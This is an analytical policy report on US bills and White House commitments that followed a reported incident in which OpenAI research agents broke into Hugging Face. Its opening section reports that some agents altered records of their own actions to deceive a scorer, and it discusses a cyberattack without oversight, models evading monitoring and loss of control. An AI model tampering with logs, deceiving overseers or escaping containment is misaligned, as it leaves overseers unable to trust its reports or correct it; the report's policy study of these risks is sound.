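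Some agents altered the records of their own actions, which may be the most important finding for anyone writing an inspection law. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The alterations it found were small, easy to spot and mainly meant to deceive the scorer. But a model may be able to change the company logs that an auditor relies on.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* was more useful than METR's report on the company's own failures. It covered the months before the attack and the slow detection, which METR had agreed not to investigate. It also disclosed that the main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Legislators needed both reports, but neither independently assessed OpenAI's safeguards.

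METR's method had a serious weakness. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had made up about 5% of the attackers. In one case the model failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Some readers thought the terms were too generous to OpenAI. One commenter on the report's LessWrong forum page, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, praised the investigators but said the work was not truly independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that Congress require companies to grant it after serious incidents.

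### Testing, shutdown and reporting bills

Senator Mark Warner, who made the claim about Mythos and classified systems in June, had already proposed before OpenAI's disclosure that companies with the most powerful models submit them to the NSA for testing before public release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Warner said afterwards that the incident was "precisely why" the country needed such testing. But pre-release testing would not have covered the prototype in this incident, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The attack also happened during a test, so it would matter where and how the NSA tested a model.

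On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Officials could order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. Companies would also have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Sobel's amendment in Britain would have placed a similar requirement on data centres. The power to order a shutdown would have helped little during the July attack, because neither OpenAI nor the government knew that a model needed to be shut down.

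Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act deals with that lack of information. Developers of the most advanced models would have seven days to report dangerous abilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. Legislators would no longer have to depend on company announcements or briefing invitations to learn about such incidents.

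### The FRONTIER Act

The longest of the July bills is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its duties increase with the size of the company. A model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
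|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

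An auditor checks each year whether a company followed its own safety framework, while a verifier judges whether that framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This will be hard to apply, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that forecast to justify a large danger.

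"Catastrophic risk" has a long definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of it, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in ways that public sources do not
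- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack without oversight, but nobody reported harm close to that scale. OpenAI would probably still have had to report it, because the bill lists loss of control as a "critical safety incident" in its own right. The bill requires reports within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

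That limit would have changed very little in July. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough information to believe an incident has happened, and OpenAI told the public a day after it found the evidence. Moran's seven-day limit presumably has the same problem. The FRONTIER Act's other duties might have helped more. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and verifiers would have access to the companies' staff and systems. A competent verifier could have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was weak before the agents exploited it.

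Congress would learn less under this bill than under Moran's. The Commerce Department would report on safety incidents once a year from 2028, combining the details and removing the companies' names. Legislators would learn of an individual case promptly only if it led to an emergency order.

Such an order would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if a company used it only internally. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. These orders would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a similar power, so Congress would have to decide which department is in charge before passing both bills.

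CAISI, the government's existing testing office, does not appear in the summary. The June draft would have given it a permanent basis in law and had it analyse the audit reports. The July bill instead gives the main regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, mainly criticises how little the bill does to set up that office. The bill defines the under secretary in one sentence as someone the Commerce Secretary appoints, and the summary lists no section that provides a staff or budget. CAISI's staff already know how to test models, so the department would be wise to use them.

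### Later proposals and the state of the bills

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors, wanted to add rules on containment, or how developers keep a model under test away from outside systems. The bill assumes that verifiers will examine containment but does not specify what companies must do. On August 24, Subramanyam said he was seeking "explicit containment prescription guidelines" and asked for advice on writing them, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

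Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another AI safety bill in September. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cited sources who thought it was the only one with a realistic chance of passing before the November elections. In October senators proposed a bill on AI used by the Pentagon, which could build on the contractor standards in the 2026 defence act. Rules for the Pentagon's suppliers might not have covered OpenAI's prototype either, since the company had no plans to sell it.

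| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's testing plan | NSA | Proposed before July 21 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Introduced in the House in July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce | Introduced in the House by August 6 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | With two House committees on September 9 |
| Containment rules | Commerce, through the FRONTIER Act | Planned amendment in August |
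| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | Not public | Under negotiation on September 10 |
| Bill on AI used by the Pentagon | Pentagon | Proposed in the Senate in October |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no committee vote on the FRONTIER Act. Subramanyam had hoped for one in September. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them. Sponsors usually avoid that deadline by attaching their bills to the yearly defence act.

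### How much the incident changed

Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call on an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues had released on June 4. The draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), already provided for licensed verifiers, set the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and made loss of control a reportable incident. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework that week, so the company was trying to shape the law weeks before the break-in.

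Between June and July, the sponsors added cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk. They also made it a reportable incident for a model to deceive its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in is unlikely to have prompted either addition, because Trahan's summary contains both and its file name is dated July 21, the day OpenAI took responsibility. The deception clause is much more likely to have come from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which has a nearly identical clause.

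The June draft of the bill counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident, which describes July's events fairly well. The sponsors dropped that item, which made the bill fit the incident less well.

The break-in gave the FRONTIER Act's sponsors a new argument. In their announcement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin said that an AI system had broken out "just this week" and that such incidents should not stay behind closed doors. Subramanyam gave the incident as his reason for his containment rules, which makes them the clearest case of it affecting a bill's content.

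It is harder to judge whether the break-in led to the Kill Switch Act. Lieu presented the bill as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue", and it appeared two days after the disclosure. That left enough time to finish a short bill but little to come up with the idea, and Sobel had proposed a similar power in Britain in March. Warner's plan came before the disclosure, so the incident cannot have led to it. According to LaCasse, the Senate negotiators were motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction.

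Researchers visibly influenced the bills, but their influence is hard to trace to particular clauses. Representative Scott Peters said that "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" had improved the FRONTIER Act after the June draft, but he did not name any of them. METR's findings came out a month after the July bills, so they could have affected only later amendments and questions. The findings did reach legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders invited Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, to a closed briefing for members of both parties in September, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. A public hearing would have let outsiders hear which findings the senators thought important. Senator Josh Hawley had meanwhile sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack for a planned subcommittee investigation, with answers due by October 1.

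### The White House's voluntary route

While Congress debated, the White House negotiated with the companies. The June executive order had told agencies to design a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release, and officials finished it by the August 1 deadline. In August they described its main points to a handful of technology companies but did not publish it. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right asked officials to publish it in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Another group, Protect Democracy, sued to obtain it.

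A more public agreement followed on September 29, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter described the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

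Speed is the best argument for this approach. Even if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act the day it was introduced, large developers could have waited until July 2027 to hire their first auditors. Officials can also revise a voluntary commitment quickly when models change. Cooperation can also produce more than a law would require. OpenAI, for example, invited METR back twice and gave it data that no statute required.

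But the company also chose the dates that METR could examine and agreed to only seven questions. A company under a voluntary accord can limit its auditor in similar ways, or stop cooperating. The FRONTIER Act would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, forbid payment that depends on the result, and fine a company up to $1 million a day for each violation. The rules of the August process are also secret, so neither Congress nor outside researchers can judge a review conducted under them.

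OpenAI told congressional offices in September that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements. This weakens the claim that a law would discourage companies from cooperating, though OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer one federal law to many state ones.

### One federal standard or many state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Lawyers call this preemption. According to Trahan's summary, the bill is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate how people use AI, and set rules for the AI they buy.

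There is a good case for a national rule on how companies build frontier models. A company trains a model once and offers it in every state, so fifty sets of audits would mostly repeat the same work. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, supported the split between federal rules for developers and state rules for use. It also praised the sponsors for leaving today's technical standards out of the statute.

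The June draft went further and would have banned state laws about AI development in general for three years. Its opponents called it "a giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption in the July bill and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had included a section against retaliation. The July text would let employees report a safety incident confidentially, as any member of the public could, but the summary mentions no protection from being fired for it.

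States are also moving faster than Congress. California recently passed a law under which the state will designate its own independent verifiers, as the federal FRONTIER Act also proposes to do. The federal bill would probably block California's programme. In exchange, state attorneys general could receive the federal incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules, although a suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would pause theirs.

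Even supporters of a single national standard might worry about how the bill would create one. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system, so companies could go months without having to report to anyone unless the ban on state rules started later. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong essay, warned that a court might also strike down the federal transparency duties. Because nothing in the bill ties the two parts together, the ban on state laws would then remain in force with no federal rules to replace them. The essay proposes adding one sentence to the bill to fix this.
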